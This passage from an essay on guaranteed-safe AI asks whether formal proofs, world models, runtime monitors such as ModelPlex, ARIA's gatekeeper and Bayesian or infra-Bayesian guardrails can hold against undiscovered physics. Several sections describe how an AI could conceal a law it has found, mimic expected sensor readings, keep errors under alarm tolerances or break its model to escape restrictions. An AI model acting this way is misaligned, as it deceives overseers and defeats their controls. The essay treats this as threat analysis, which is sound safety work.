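The best-documented derivation concerns gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists calculate the probability of a collision from a quantity called an amplitude. For one class of gluon collisions, they had often presumed that the simplest approximation to the amplitude was zero, because a nonzero answer for n gluons would need n factors of momentum and the calculation supplies at most n − 2. But this argument involves a choice that becomes impossible, much like dividing by zero, when the momenta line up in a special way.

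Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues showed in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026) that the amplitude does not vanish in this special case. Their formula already had 32 terms for six gluons. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro conjectured a simple formula for any number of gluons in part of this special case, and an internal OpenAI model proved it. The proof took 12 hours, according to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026), and the physicists then spent a week checking the calculations by hand and writing the paper. Andrew Strominger, one of the physicists, chose the problem because it was easy to state clearly but had resisted earlier efforts.

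Lupsasca, who works at OpenAI, called this the first significant discovery in theoretical physics by an AI. Anthropic (2026), a competitor, commented that the nonzero amplitude was the main result and would have been interesting without the AI's formula. The special case requires complex momenta or a spacetime with two time dimensions, so no collider could produce it, and the result follows entirely from known equations. Even so, experts had believed the effect was absent because they overlooked an exception in their own argument, which is a small example of a kind of mistake that matters for proofs.

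Other tests show how much calculation AI can now do. Sky News Arabia reports that an OpenAI model solved 49 of 50 unpublished physics problems, and that some of its disagreements with the experts exposed mistakes in their solutions. In another experiment, ChatGPT and Claude chose a topic in high-energy physics and within hours drafted a paper that people then needed weeks to check.

### The Yang–Mills proof

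The largest result concerns Yang–Mills theory, the equations behind every known force except gravity. Physicists have used them successfully for decades, but nobody had proved that they define a consistent theory without approximations. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved this. The proof builds on methods that the mathematical physicist Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten thinks "ten Balabans" would have finished the proof by the 1990s (Mint, *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*).

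OpenAI asked five physicists, chaired by David Gross, to examine the proof. It consists of about a million lines of Lean and a 1,147-page explanation, which the committee members do not claim to fully understand. Douglas, Gross and colleagues write in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that a computer can settle whether the formal proof is valid. The hard part was deciding whether it proved what OpenAI had announced. The first formal theorem was too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed.

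The Columbia mathematician Peter Woit argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the model proved only a weak kind of existence, which the official statement of the problem explicitly excludes. OpenAI had also claimed a proof for a "unified completion of the Standard Model". Woit objects in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that this theory has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to give particles mass. The committee's approval covered only pure Yang–Mills theory.

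Even by OpenAI's account, the proof is about equations that physicists already had. Witten calls it a very important milestone but doubts that it will change how physicists work. Vishnu Jejjala, a theorist in Johannesburg, says in Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim* that proving a stated theorem is a different task from choosing the right physical principles.

These results are rediscoveries, better calculations and unrecognised consequences of known laws, not new fundamental laws. They are some evidence about which kind of missing physics an AI would find first, but weak evidence about superintelligence, because the people who chose the tasks mostly asked for derivations. A system with its own laboratory might do better at tasks other than derivation.

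### From reliable plans to accurate models

Some critics of guaranteed safe AI think the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that makes complicated plans and carries them out reliably. They argue that if an AI can be that dangerous, a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible.

This is a good answer to the objection that the world is unpredictable in principle. It is less reassuring when the danger comes from undiscovered physics, because the accurate model may exist only inside the AI. People may not be able to build such a model in time, even though one is possible. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models that people can audit, and a neural network's internal workings do not meet that standard.

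The AI's model may also be too narrow for a safety proof, because the AI only needs to predict what will happen if it follows its own plan. An engineer who wants to prove that the braking vehicle always stops in time needs to know about every road surface it might meet, but a saboteur who wants it to crash only needs to know about one icy bend. Similarly, an AI could know one way to disturb a chip without having a general theory of the effect.

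Reliable action does not always require a model, either. Thompson's circuit worked almost perfectly, although neither he nor his algorithm had a description of the effects it used. An AI that could practise unobserved might learn a physical trick in the same way, leaving no law for anyone to extract. The argument from reliable plans is stronger when a plan has to work the first time because trial and error would reveal it.

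### Asking the AI what it knows

Suppose the AI has an explicit law and its developers ask for it. Checking the law would usually be easier than discovering it, because the AI could say which experiment to do and what result to expect. The developers would then have to add the law to the world model.

Some tools for this exist in simple form. *Bridging the Gap Between Scientific Laws Derived by AI Systems* (2025) describes AI-Noether, a program that finds the smallest set of axioms that must be added to accepted ones to derive a newly found law. So far it handles only laws that are polynomial equations, such as Kepler's third law. *Formalization of QFT* (Douglas, Hoback and colleagues, 2026) formalizes in Lean a quantum field theory whose particles do not interact.

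These tools help with what the AI discloses, but they cannot show that it has disclosed everything. Developers could ask it to predict the results of new experiments and look for predictions that are more accurate than its disclosed theory allows. This might catch a careless system, but one hiding a law could give the disclosed theory's predictions instead. Yudkowsky's humans similarly pretend to be stupid so that the aliens will not realise what they have worked out.

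Developers could also ask a second AI the same questions. They would learn more if it reported an effect that the first left out than if the two agreed, because systems trained on similar data may miss the same effects or have the same reasons to hide them.

A more direct method would be to read the AI's beliefs from its internal workings. Dalrymple and colleagues, discussing a rule that an AI must never give advice it believes to be harmful, say that extracting beliefs from a black-box model is difficult. Even a perfect method would show only what the AI believed at the time. The AI might derive a new law the next day, so the developers would have to keep checking and update the proof whenever the AI's beliefs about physics changed.

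Without such a method, confidence that the disclosure is complete depends largely on trusting the AI. This undermines one of the main attractions of formal proof, that nobody has to trust whoever produced it.

Even when an AI hides nothing, its results can be disclosed slowly and in a form that is hard to use. According to OpenAI's timeline, which Woit quotes in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, its models produced the Yang–Mills proof on 9 September. The company announced the result 47 days later, and the committee released the last of the material it held after 77 days. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof of another OpenAI result, on the equations of fluid flow, did not match the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean version is probably a correct solution. Overseers who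 relied on the paper alone would have misunderstood what the computer had verified.

Finally, some discoveries may be dangerous to disclose. Nielsen argues that a deep understanding of nature inevitably has both good and harmful uses. He recalls that the American nuclear weapons designer Ted Taylor told a journalist there was a way to build a bomb "so simple that I just don't want to describe it". The remark prompted at least two people to work out plausible designs. An AI might therefore have a legitimate reason to give its developers a rule, such as a voltage limit for a certain device, without the law behind it. They could add the rule to the specification, but they could not check that it was strict enough.

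## Can the system be kept where the physics is known?

Developers may not need to know all of physics if they can keep an AI system away from the parts they don't know. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that the safety specification also forbid anything from moving the system outside the domains where current theories are known to be accurate. The verifier would then have to prove both that the system causes no harm and that it never leaves those domains.

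Keeping the system in the domain where the physics is known is the most direct answer to the objection, since nobody would have to guess the undiscovered laws. But it looks circular, because the proof that the system stays in that domain uses a world model that is reliable only if the system stays there.

### Why the argument is not circular

Suppose engineers have tested their model of a chip up to 85 °C, and nobody knows how the chip behaves above that. The air around it is at 25 °C, the chip uses at most 20 watts, and each watt warms it by 2.5 °C, so according to the model it never gets hotter than 75 °C. An unknown effect that begins only at 85 °C cannot heat the chip to that temperature. Something else would have to heat it from 75 to 85 °C, and according to the model, which is right in that range, nothing does.

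The general argument works the same way. Let D be the set of states in which the model is accurate. For any state s, let N(s) be the set of states that can come next in nature, and M(s) the set that can come next according to the model. There are two premises:

1. For every s in D, N(s) ⊆ M(s). The model allows everything that nature allows.
2. For every s in D, M(s) ⊆ D. According to the model, no step leads out of D.

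Suppose a real system starts in D and later leaves it. Its last state before it first leaves is in D, so the model allows the system's next step (premise 1). Every step the model allows from that state ends in D (premise 2), so the system is still in D after that step, which is a contradiction.

A verifier can prove premise 2, which is only about the model. Premise 1 is an empirical claim, but it is far weaker than the claim that the model is right everywhere, and present theories have passed very precise tests within D. Real systems change continuously instead of in steps, so engineers should leave a margin, such as the chip's 10 °C, by proving that the system stays in a region slightly smaller than the one they have tested.

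### Variables that the model leaves out

Premise 1 is stronger than it looks, because "every state in D" means every complete physical state, not just every set of instrument readings. A complete state is a pair (x, y), where x stands for the variables in the model and y for everything else. Engineers define D by limits on x, such as a temperature below 85 °C, but when they tested the model, y had only ordinary values, which form the set Y₀.

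The tests support premise 1 when x is in D and y is in Y₀. The verifier can prove that x stays in D, but it can't prove that y stays in Y₀, because y isn't in the model. If y moves outside Y₀, the model may fail even if x stays in D.

The attacks on memory chips could work while the temperature and voltage stayed within the manufacturer's limits. The missing variable was how often a program used each cell. Engineers can add this variable to a model now that they know about it, but nobody knows which variable to add for an undiscovered law.

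If Carroll is right, this problem is smaller, because one limit on the energy of each particle would exclude many unknown effects. The limit would not exclude a force that depended on how particles are arranged, since a machine might produce such a force without giving any particle much energy. The domain requirement is therefore only as reliable as our reasons for thinking that energy and a few other quantities are the right ones to limit.

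People can also take a system out of its domain, D. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people by specifying a set of things they might do and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. If that set includes building a powerful particle accelerator, the verifier can't prove that energies will stay within the limit. If the set leaves this out, the proof doesn't cover an AI that persuades a physicist to build one, which even a system that only answers questions could do.

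### What the limits would forbid

The table gives some examples of limits that a specification might contain.

| Limit | Still allowed | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10⁹ eV per particle | Chemistry, computer chips, nuclear reactors, radiotherapy | Particle colliders and most of the large X-ray sources that biologists use to study proteins |
| At most 23 grams per cubic centimetre, just above the densest element | All ordinary materials | Fusion experiments that compress fuel with lasers |
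| Only materials on an approved list | Running existing factories and power grids | Developing new drugs, alloys and batteries |
| Only machines of a design that people have already tested | Operating and repairing existing equipment | Designing new chips and scientific instruments |

The energy limit would rule out few useful activities, since most of medicine, farming and manufacturing stays far below it. Raising it to 10¹¹ eV, the energy up to which experiments have tested the Core Theory, would allow the X-ray sources too. But an energy limit protects only against new laws that appear at high energies. The superconducting ceramic discovered in 1986 works at far less than one electronvolt per particle, so no energy limit would have excluded it.

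A list of approved materials would have excluded the ceramic, but it would also have stopped Bednorz and Müller from making it. Limits strict enough to prevent surprises from known physics forbid much of the research that people hope a superintelligence would do. Such limits are better suited to jobs such as balancing a power grid, where the equipment already exists and the aim is to run it well.

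### Checking the model while the system runs

A runtime monitor compares what happens with what the model predicted. This can provide some evidence about whether the model is accurate on a particular day, which a proof completed in advance cannot show. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to allow runtime monitoring because the designers' assumptions may hold only part of the time.

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) describes a way to build such monitors and prove them correct. The method starts from a safety proof about a model of a machine and its surroundings. From the model it derives a formula that a computer can quickly evaluate while the machine runs. If the formula is true, the model allows the machine's latest step, so the safety proof covers it. If the formula is false, the proof no longer applies and a fallback controller takes over.

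Their main example is a water tank that must not overflow. At least once every ε seconds, a controller reads the amount of water x and chooses a flow f, which is negative when the tank drains. If the tank holds at most m, the flow must satisfy

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε

so that even ε seconds of filling cannot raise the water above m. The model predicts that the tank will contain x + ft after t seconds. ModelPlex derives three monitors:

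- The controller monitor checks that the chosen flow obeys the rule before the valves move.
- The model monitor checks at the next reading that the water level is what the model predicted.
- The prediction monitor checks in advance that the tank would stay safe even if the water departed from the model by up to a stated amount.

It would be simpler to watch for an overflow, but by then it would be too late to prevent one.

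Mitsch and Platzer simulated a tank with a maximum level of 1 and a controller that acted every two seconds. After four seconds, the controller monitor blocked an unsafe flow, and the fallback drained the tank. Between 12 and 14 seconds, the simulation added an inflow of 0.05 per second that was not in the model. The model monitor detected it at 14 seconds, soon enough for the fallback to keep the tank safe. A monitor that checked only the controller would have missed the added inflow, because the controller was working correctly.

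Checking the physics as well as the controls is the main advance over Simplex, an older method for switching from an experimental controller to a trusted one, as *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains. The monitors also take little computation to run. Mitsch and Platzer's software derived controller monitors for the tank, a robot and two driver-assistance systems in under 24 seconds each, and the largest contained 163 arithmetic and logical operations.

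However, the fallback is proved safe only if the real system cannot depart from the model by more than a known amount between readings. Without such a bound, the monitor still detects departures when it takes a reading, but the fallback is only a best effort, without a guarantee of safety. Mitsch and Platzer say that no guarantee is possible if reality might be arbitrarily far from the model.

This condition is a serious problem when the departure comes from new physics. Engineers can estimate how much a valve leaks, and experiments limit how strong an undiscovered force could be in the conditions physicists have tested. In untested conditions, there may be no basis for a bound. The fallback is therefore least reliable once the system has left the known domain, which is when people would most need it.

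### A monitor for the braking vehicle

In the braking example, the model uses a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, but worn tyres reduce the actual deceleration to 4.5. After 0.1 seconds of braking from 20 m/s, the model predicts a speed of 19.5 m/s and the true speed is 19.55 m/s. A speedometer accurate to within 0.1 m/s cannot reliably detect a difference of 0.05 m/s.

A monitor that compares each reading only with the one before might never detect the problem, because the discrepancy is only 0.05 m/s at each check. If the monitor ignores discrepancies of up to 0.1 m/s per check to avoid constant false alarms, a true deceleration as low as 4 m/s² could pass every check. Mitsch and Platzer address this by including such tolerances in the model before proving it safe. The proof would then have to allow for a deceleration of 4 m/s², and the guaranteed stopping distance would rise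 from 40 to 50 metres.

Comparing each reading with the speed at the start of braking works better, because the discrepancy grows over time. After 0.4 seconds it reaches 0.2 m/s, which is too large to be explained by the sensor's error. By then the vehicle is travelling at 18.2 m/s and needs 36.8 metres to stop, but it has only 32.4 metres left. The fallback is to brake, which can't help because the vehicle is already braking as hard as it can.

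A second brake that provided 6 metres per second squared of deceleration would solve the problem if it engaged within the first 1.6 seconds. But if it acted through the same worn tyres, it would be no stronger than the first. A fallback helps only if it doesn't depend on whatever has gone wrong. When the cause is unknown physics, nobody can be sure which equipment it affects.

The monitor is more useful if it detects the error before an emergency. If an earlier stop had revealed the worn tyres, the vehicle could have limited its speed to 68 km/h, from which it can stop within 40 metres even if it decelerates at only 4.5 m/s².

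### Learning after the model fails

Switching to a fallback may keep a machine safe, but it doesn't improve the model. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), Fulton and Platzer combined ModelPlex with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. While observations match the model, their program can choose only actions proved safe. When observations don't match, the program can choose any action.

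They tested this on a simulated car that had to follow another car without hitting it. After 100,000 training steps, they ran each learned policy from 12,848 starting positions. The car crashed in 10,492 of these runs with ordinary learning and in none with their method. However, with their method the car usually avoided a crash by falling too far behind, and it kept a steady following distance in only 473 runs.

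Next they made the model wrong by occasionally moving the cars two units closer together. Their method then led to 5 crashes, compared with 10,561 for ordinary learning. Rewarding the program for returning to conditions the model covered reduced crashes from 41 to 34 under the largest disturbances they tried.

These are good results, but no proof covers what the program does after the model fails. Allowing any action at that point may be reasonable for cruise control, because a wrong model is no guide to which actions are safe. It would be dangerous with a superintelligence, which could escape every restriction by making the model fail once.

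*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) replaced this rule. The newer program starts with several candidate models, each with its own safety proof. It takes only actions that are safe according to every candidate, and discards a candidate when observations contradict it. For example, a vehicle might start with candidate decelerations of 4, 4.5 and 5 m/s². It would first allow 50 metres for stopping, and could safely reduce this to 44.4 metres once it had braked enough to rule out 4 m/s².

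The new program provably never violates the specification if one of the candidates is accurate. Across 1,000 simulated training runs in which the car's acceleration differed from the command by an unknown factor, it had no crashes, while the 2018 method had 204. The program can also choose experiments that distinguish between candidates, provided every remaining candidate classifies the experiment as safe.

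The candidates come from changes that engineers already know to consider, such as sensor noise, an unknown braking force or an obstacle that turns out to move. An undiscovered law would probably not be among them. If observations contradicted every candidate, the algorithm as published would allow every action, because it would have no candidates left with which to rule any out. Developers could easily make the system shut down instead, but they would again need a fallback that works under unknown physics.

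More recent proposals would let an AI system write new candidate world models itself. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, gives the example of a robot that delivers packages in a warehouse. After training mainly in one corridor, the robot finds a shortcut that its world model predicts is safe, although the robot has never seen the forklifts that use that route. A verifier that tracked how much evidence supports each part of the model would mark the shortcut as uncertified. If the usual corridor were blocked, a language model would write a new world model as a short program, and the verifier would check it against the specification.

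This attractive idea would turn D into a map that grows as evidence accumulates, but it is a research agenda without experiments. Delgrange notes that current methods either assume an accurate model of the dangers or do not scale to large environments. Experience of a route is also weak evidence about variables nobody measured there. And if the AI writes the model, a proof that it meets the specification is not evidence that the model is true.

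### Irreversible harm and hidden effects

A model monitor detects new physics only after that physics has had some effect. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to machines with incomplete sensor information. According to the paper, the system could recover in the model if the fallback acted as soon as a violation began. In the real world, recovery may be impossible. At Castle Bravo, the designers learned from the explosion itself that their model was wrong.

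Developers can reduce this risk by approaching dangerous conditions gradually. The physicists who built the first nuclear reactor added uranium in stages and counted neutrons as they went. If each neutron produces k new ones on average, a single neutron leads to a total of

1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k)

as long as k is below 1. The total is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99, so the physicists could see the self-sustaining reaction coming. But they knew to count neutrons because they already understood the reaction. Small steps give no warning of an effect that starts abruptly or shows up in a quantity nobody is measuring.

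A capable system might also avoid triggering the monitor. If it knew what the sensors measured, it could keep those readings normal while changing something else, or keep every discrepancy within the tolerance that prevents false alarms. It could also behave as the model predicts until a single action could achieve its goal. The simulations of tanks and cars used disturbances that their designers had chosen, not ones that an opponent was trying to hide, so they provide little evidence about this risk.

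A controller monitor is harder to deceive because it checks each action in advance, regardless of why the action was chosen, but it blocks only actions that the world model classifies as unsafe. Adding different kinds of sensors and taking readings at unpredictable times would make concealment harder, but neither would reveal an effect that none of the sensors can detect.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

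The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, set out to build many of these tools. Dalrymple (2024), who directed the programme, presented its original thesis in *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA (2025) put the programme's budget at £59 million and described its goal as a "gatekeeper", an AI that uses scientific world models and mathematical proofs to identify and reduce the risks of other AI agents. The gatekeeper would stand between a powerful AI that nobody fully trusts and the system that AI is meant to control, such as a power grid.

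If a gatekeeper rejects a plan, or a monitor finds that the world model is wrong, a backup controller has to take over. Dalrymple and colleagues describe one for self-driving vehicles. The main system meets the full specification in a listed set of situations. The backup meets only a smaller core specification, but its world model makes weaker assumptions about the surroundings. The monitor should predict when the main system's assumptions are about to fail and switch to the backup in time. There could be several levels of backup.

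Weaker assumptions make the backup less vulnerable to new physics, since there are fewer of them to fail. But the backup still needs working chips, sensors and brakes, and an unknown effect could disable them along with the main system.

ARIA changed its plans before it had built a general-purpose gatekeeper. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA had intended to give £18 million to a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning, while other teams applied the gatekeeper to energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. Under ARIA's call for proposals, the machine-learning work was due to run from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027, but ARIA cancelled it in late 2025, shortly before applications closed. In an interview published that November (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple explained that ordinary progress in AI would probably soon provide many of the capabilities he had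 wanted to fund.

In 2026 ARIA shifted the planned applications mainly towards cybersecurity, as the programme entered a new phase after Dalrymple's leadership. ARIA later explained in a new thesis that it had moved the £18 million to software tools for the programme. It also judged that countries had become less likely to agree on a gatekeeper procedure in time, and decided to focus on making society more resilient.

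None of these reasons involves undiscovered physics. The new focus suits formal proof, because a world model for software is mostly digital and depends on physics mainly through the hardware. But it makes the programme less likely to show whether a gatekeeper could keep a powerful AI within known physics while the AI controls physical equipment.

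## Can a guarantee hold when the laws themselves are uncertain?

Limits on energy, density or materials can keep a system within a theory's domain of validity, but developers still need the theory to determine where that domain ends. To rely less on any one theory, they could average over several, prove the system safe under every theory in a set, or assume only a few principles that would probably still hold in future physics.

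### A committee of theories

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a guardrail, a program that estimates the probability of harm from each action an AI is about to take and blocks the action if the probability is too high. They start from the idea of averaging over a list of theories instead of using a single world model. Each theory has a prior probability, which the guardrail updates by Bayes' rule as observations come in.

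They compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. The committee could average its members' estimates of harm, but the average may be much too low if the correct member is in the minority. Suppose the vehicle is due to start braking from 20 m/s when it is 45 metres from a crossing. Its deceleration is 5, 4.5 or 4 m/s² under three theories with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, so the stopping distances would be 40, 44.4 and 50 metres. Only the last theory predicts that the vehicle will overshoot, so the average chance of harm is 1%, even though the vehicle is certain to overshoot if that theory is true.

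A more cautious guardrail would use the highest estimate of harm from any theory under consideration, which can't be lower than the correct theory's estimate if that theory is among them. But then a single implausible theory could block any plan, so Bengio and colleagues consider only theories that are still plausible. They rank the theories from most to least probable and keep each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. With α at 0.5%, the guardrail keeps all three theories about the vehicle and blocks the plan.

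Let p be the prior probability of the true theory and δ an acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. If α < δp, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at all times:

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory the guardrail keeps

If p* is the current probability of the true theory, then 1/p* does not increase on average as evidence arrives. The chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is therefore at most δ, just as a gambler in a fair game has at most a 10% chance of ever multiplying a stake by ten. So with probability at least 1 − δ, p* stays above δ times its prior p, and the guardrail never drops the true theory. If the theory with a deceleration of 4 had a prior of 10%, then with an α of 0.5% the guarantee would hold with a probability of just under 95%.

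This improves on a single world model because nobody has to know in advance which theory is true, but it also makes the system more cautious. Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated ten-lever slot machine that exploded when a payout was too high. With a small α, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the player rarely died but won little, while with a large α it rejected few actions and the player died often. For values in between, it did about as well as simple averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

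### When the true law is not on the list

The guardrail in the slot-machine test started with every possible payout rule on its list, so the true one was always included. Statisticians call this assumption realizability. *Embedded Agency* (2019) defines it as the requirement that the true environment have at least some probability in the prior. If the true law is missing, then p = 0, no α is smaller than δp, and the theorem gives no bound.

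More data does not necessarily help when the true theory is missing from those being considered. If the observations are independent samples, probability concentrates on whichever theories fit the data best, which may be good enough. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes an agent that assumes a coin has a fixed bias and that its flips are independent. If the coin in fact alternates between heads and tails, the agent settles on a probability of one half, which matches the average but misses the pattern.

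Suppose the coin gives one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. At the end of each long run, the agent gives a probability of about two-thirds to the side that has just come up, but the next run consists entirely of the other side. The agent adjusts slowly, and by the time it has done so, the coin switches sides again. It never gets close to the truth, even though the rule is simple.

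New physics could be worse than the coin. The coin at least produces evidence against the agent's theories, whereas the Core Theory would fit most existing measurements about as well as the true law does. If every theory on the list leaves out the same effect, their predictions will agree and be wrong. *Embedded Agency* notes that Bayesian predictions can have limited errors without realizability, but that existing proofs of good action require it. This matters for a guardrail because it has to evaluate actions, including ones nobody has tried.

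One remedy would be to add a theory called "something else". But the guardrail can't use this theory unless someone specifies how likely it makes the observations and how much harm it predicts from each action. If it predicts the same harm as known physics, it adds no protection. If it predicts disaster from every action, the guardrail will block everything for as long as the theory remains plausible.

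Another remedy is to list every law that a computer program could express, giving shorter programs more weight. This is the idea behind Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that no real computer can carry out in full. Even if one could, a law that takes 1,000 bits to write down might have a prior of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹, so α would have to be smaller still. The guardrail would then also keep many strange theories that fit all the data so far and predict that the next action will be catastrophic. Bengio and colleagues list this kind of overcaution among their open problems.

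### Scientist AI in 2026

Bengio's larger project, Scientist AI, would build an AI that predicts without pursuing goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) sets out a formal safety argument for it. The central component is a Predictor that estimates the probability that a statement is true, given a fixed set of data. Developers would use the Predictor to answer questions and as a guardrail on other AI systems.

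The data separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so the Predictor treats a physics textbook as a record of what physicists have claimed and can divide its confidence among rival theories according to how well they explain the measurements. Training never rewards it for the consequences of its answers, so it should have no reason to develop goals or deceive anyone.

The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

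probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

The paper groups possible Predictors by how well they fit the training target. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that R is small because a harmful plan would need many coordinated errors, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards such errors.

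However, the theorem measures danger by the probabilities an ideal reasoner would assign given the data, not by what would happen. Bengio and colleagues explicitly leave open whether the data are good enough to reveal the relevant hazards. They also exclude from the guarantee any harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data, which would include mistakes caused by an undiscovered law.

Scientist AI therefore addresses a different weakness, which is that developers who ask an ordinary AI what physics it knows can't be sure it has told them everything. A Predictor that worked as intended would have no motive to hide a law it had inferred. That would be valuable, but the design is still incomplete. For instance, the paper gives requirements for the step that sorts claims from facts, but no finished algorithm. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends using Scientist AI in addition to independent verification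 and operational controls.

### Uncertainty without probabilities

Nobody has a good way to choose a prior for undiscovered laws, so it may be better not to use one. *Three Kinds of Not-Knowing* traces this idea to the economist Frank Knight, who argued in 1921 that entrepreneurs earn their profits by bearing uncertainty whose probabilities nobody can calculate. Economists now call this Knightian uncertainty. A lender may be unable to calculate the probability that a company defaults, but knows that default is possible. Uncertainty is even harder to deal with when people do not know what the possibilities are.

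A set of probability distributions is a common way to represent Knightian uncertainty. The agent calculates how well each policy would do under every distribution in the set, and chooses the one with the best worst case. Let C be the set and U the value of the outcome. The agent picks the policy π that maximises

min over P in C of E_P[U | π]

where E_P is the average under distribution P. No member of the set is more likely than any other. Dalrymple and colleagues' framework already allows a set of world models, and a proof that covers all of them works in the same way.

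Infra-Bayesianism, a theory by the AI safety researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, develops this rule into a general account of learning. Kosoy explains in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) that they devised it to handle environments missing from the agent's hypotheses. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe a single property of the environment and leave the rest open, whereas an ordinary Bayesian hypothesis describes the whole environment.

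*Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, which Appel and Kosoy posted under the names Diffractor and Vanessa, gives the example of a sequence in which every other bit is 0. An agent could learn and use this rule even if the remaining bits followed a pattern too complicated for any computer. For the vehicle, a hypothesis might be "the deceleration is at least 4", which could be true of many tyres, roads and even laws of physics. The agent imagines that an opponent called Murphy chooses everything the hypothesis leaves open in the way that is worst for the agent.

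Updating such beliefs takes some care. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, and the agent sees it and says "heads" or "tails". There are two possible sets of rules, and the agent has no probabilities for them:

- Under the first, the agent earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise.
- Under the second, it earns 0.5 whenever the coin lands tails. When the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

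Before the toss, the best plan is to say "tails" however the coin lands, which earns at least 0.5 on average under either set of rules. Saying whichever side comes up might earn only 0.25 on average. But once the coin has landed heads, an agent that thinks only about what happens next has no reason to prefer either answer, since each earns 1 under one set of rules and 0 under the other. To stick to the best plan, it has to remember what it would have earned if the coin had landed tails. Infra-Bayesian updating records this value.

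The theory is at an early stage. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) describe what they call the first working agent of this kind. It handles simple repeated choices with a few possible outcomes, and its worst losses relative to the best policy were smaller than those of ordinary learning agents. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls the general guarantees that researchers can prove so far "pretty weak".

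It also points out that neither the new theory nor the classical one can deal with traps, which are actions with irreversible consequences. If one button leads to permanent happiness and the other to permanent misery, an agent that does not know which is which cannot safely find out. Triggering a harmful effect of undiscovered physics could well be a trap.

### How wide should the set be?

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* shows how worst-case reasoning can protect an agent. Bob and Ingrid each face two yes-or-no questions whose answers they can only guess. An opponent who predicts both the true answers and their guesses chooses which question to ask. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1.

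Bob, an ordinary Bayesian, assumes that his guess has no effect on whether he is right, so the bet looks favourable. But he wins only if he would have guessed both questions correctly, which has a probability of one quarter, so he loses 47.5 cents per round on average. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, includes in her set of possibilities an opponent who picks the questions she will get wrong, so she declines to bet and loses nothing.

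Ingrid can always stay safe because refusing is free. A vehicle has to be somewhere and do something. If its deceleration may lie anywhere from 4 to 6 m/s², the safe distance at 20 m/s is 50 metres, because only the lowest value matters for the proof. The distance grows quickly as the range becomes wider:

| Lowest deceleration in the set (m/s²) | Safe stopping distance |
|---|---|
| 4 | 50 metres |
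| 2 | 100 metres |
| 1 | 200 metres |
| 0.1 | 2 kilometres |
| 0.01 | 20 kilometres |
| 0 | No distance is safe |

A set wide enough to cover any possible physics would include laws under which the brakes do nothing. Parking the vehicle would not help, because other laws in the set would push a parked vehicle into a crowd. Every action would have the same disastrous worst case, so the rule would give no reason to prefer one over another. A narrow set may leave out the true law, but one that covers every possible law permits no action. Level 5 guarantees, which must hold in every possible world, have the same problem.

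Infra-Bayesians can reply that their agent isn't paralysed by trying to prepare for every conceivable disaster, because it still has a prior over its partial hypotheses, and one of these might limit how likely a particular disaster is. The agent doesn't have to describe the whole world, but its guarantee then depends on at least one of those hypotheses being true of some part of it. The hypothesis "the deceleration is at least 4", for example, is false if an unknown effect disables the brakes.

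In conditions that physicists have tested, experiments can determine how wide the set should be. Suppose measurements show that no undiscovered force could change the vehicle's deceleration by more than 0.001 m/s². Lowering the minimum deceleration from 4 to 3.999 m/s² adds only about 1.3 centimetres to the safe distance. A proof could therefore allow for every force that experiments have not excluded with almost no increase in that distance. The choice between a risky set and a useless one is hard to avoid only in untested conditions.

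After the 2024 paper on guaranteed safe AI appeared, a critic on an online forum argued that a conservative world model adds little, because most of the difficulty is in making the model predict well at all. To check a computer program, for example, the model has to distinguish safe code from code that exploits an unknown security flaw. If it couldn't, it would have to reject both, and nobody could run any software.

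A defender answered that the model needs to predict only what matters for the specification. Engineers can prove that a bridge will survive an earthquake of a given strength without modelling the climate, and cryptographers can prove properties of a protocol without modelling the people who use it. The critic was not persuaded, since almost anything might affect a variable that matters for safety.

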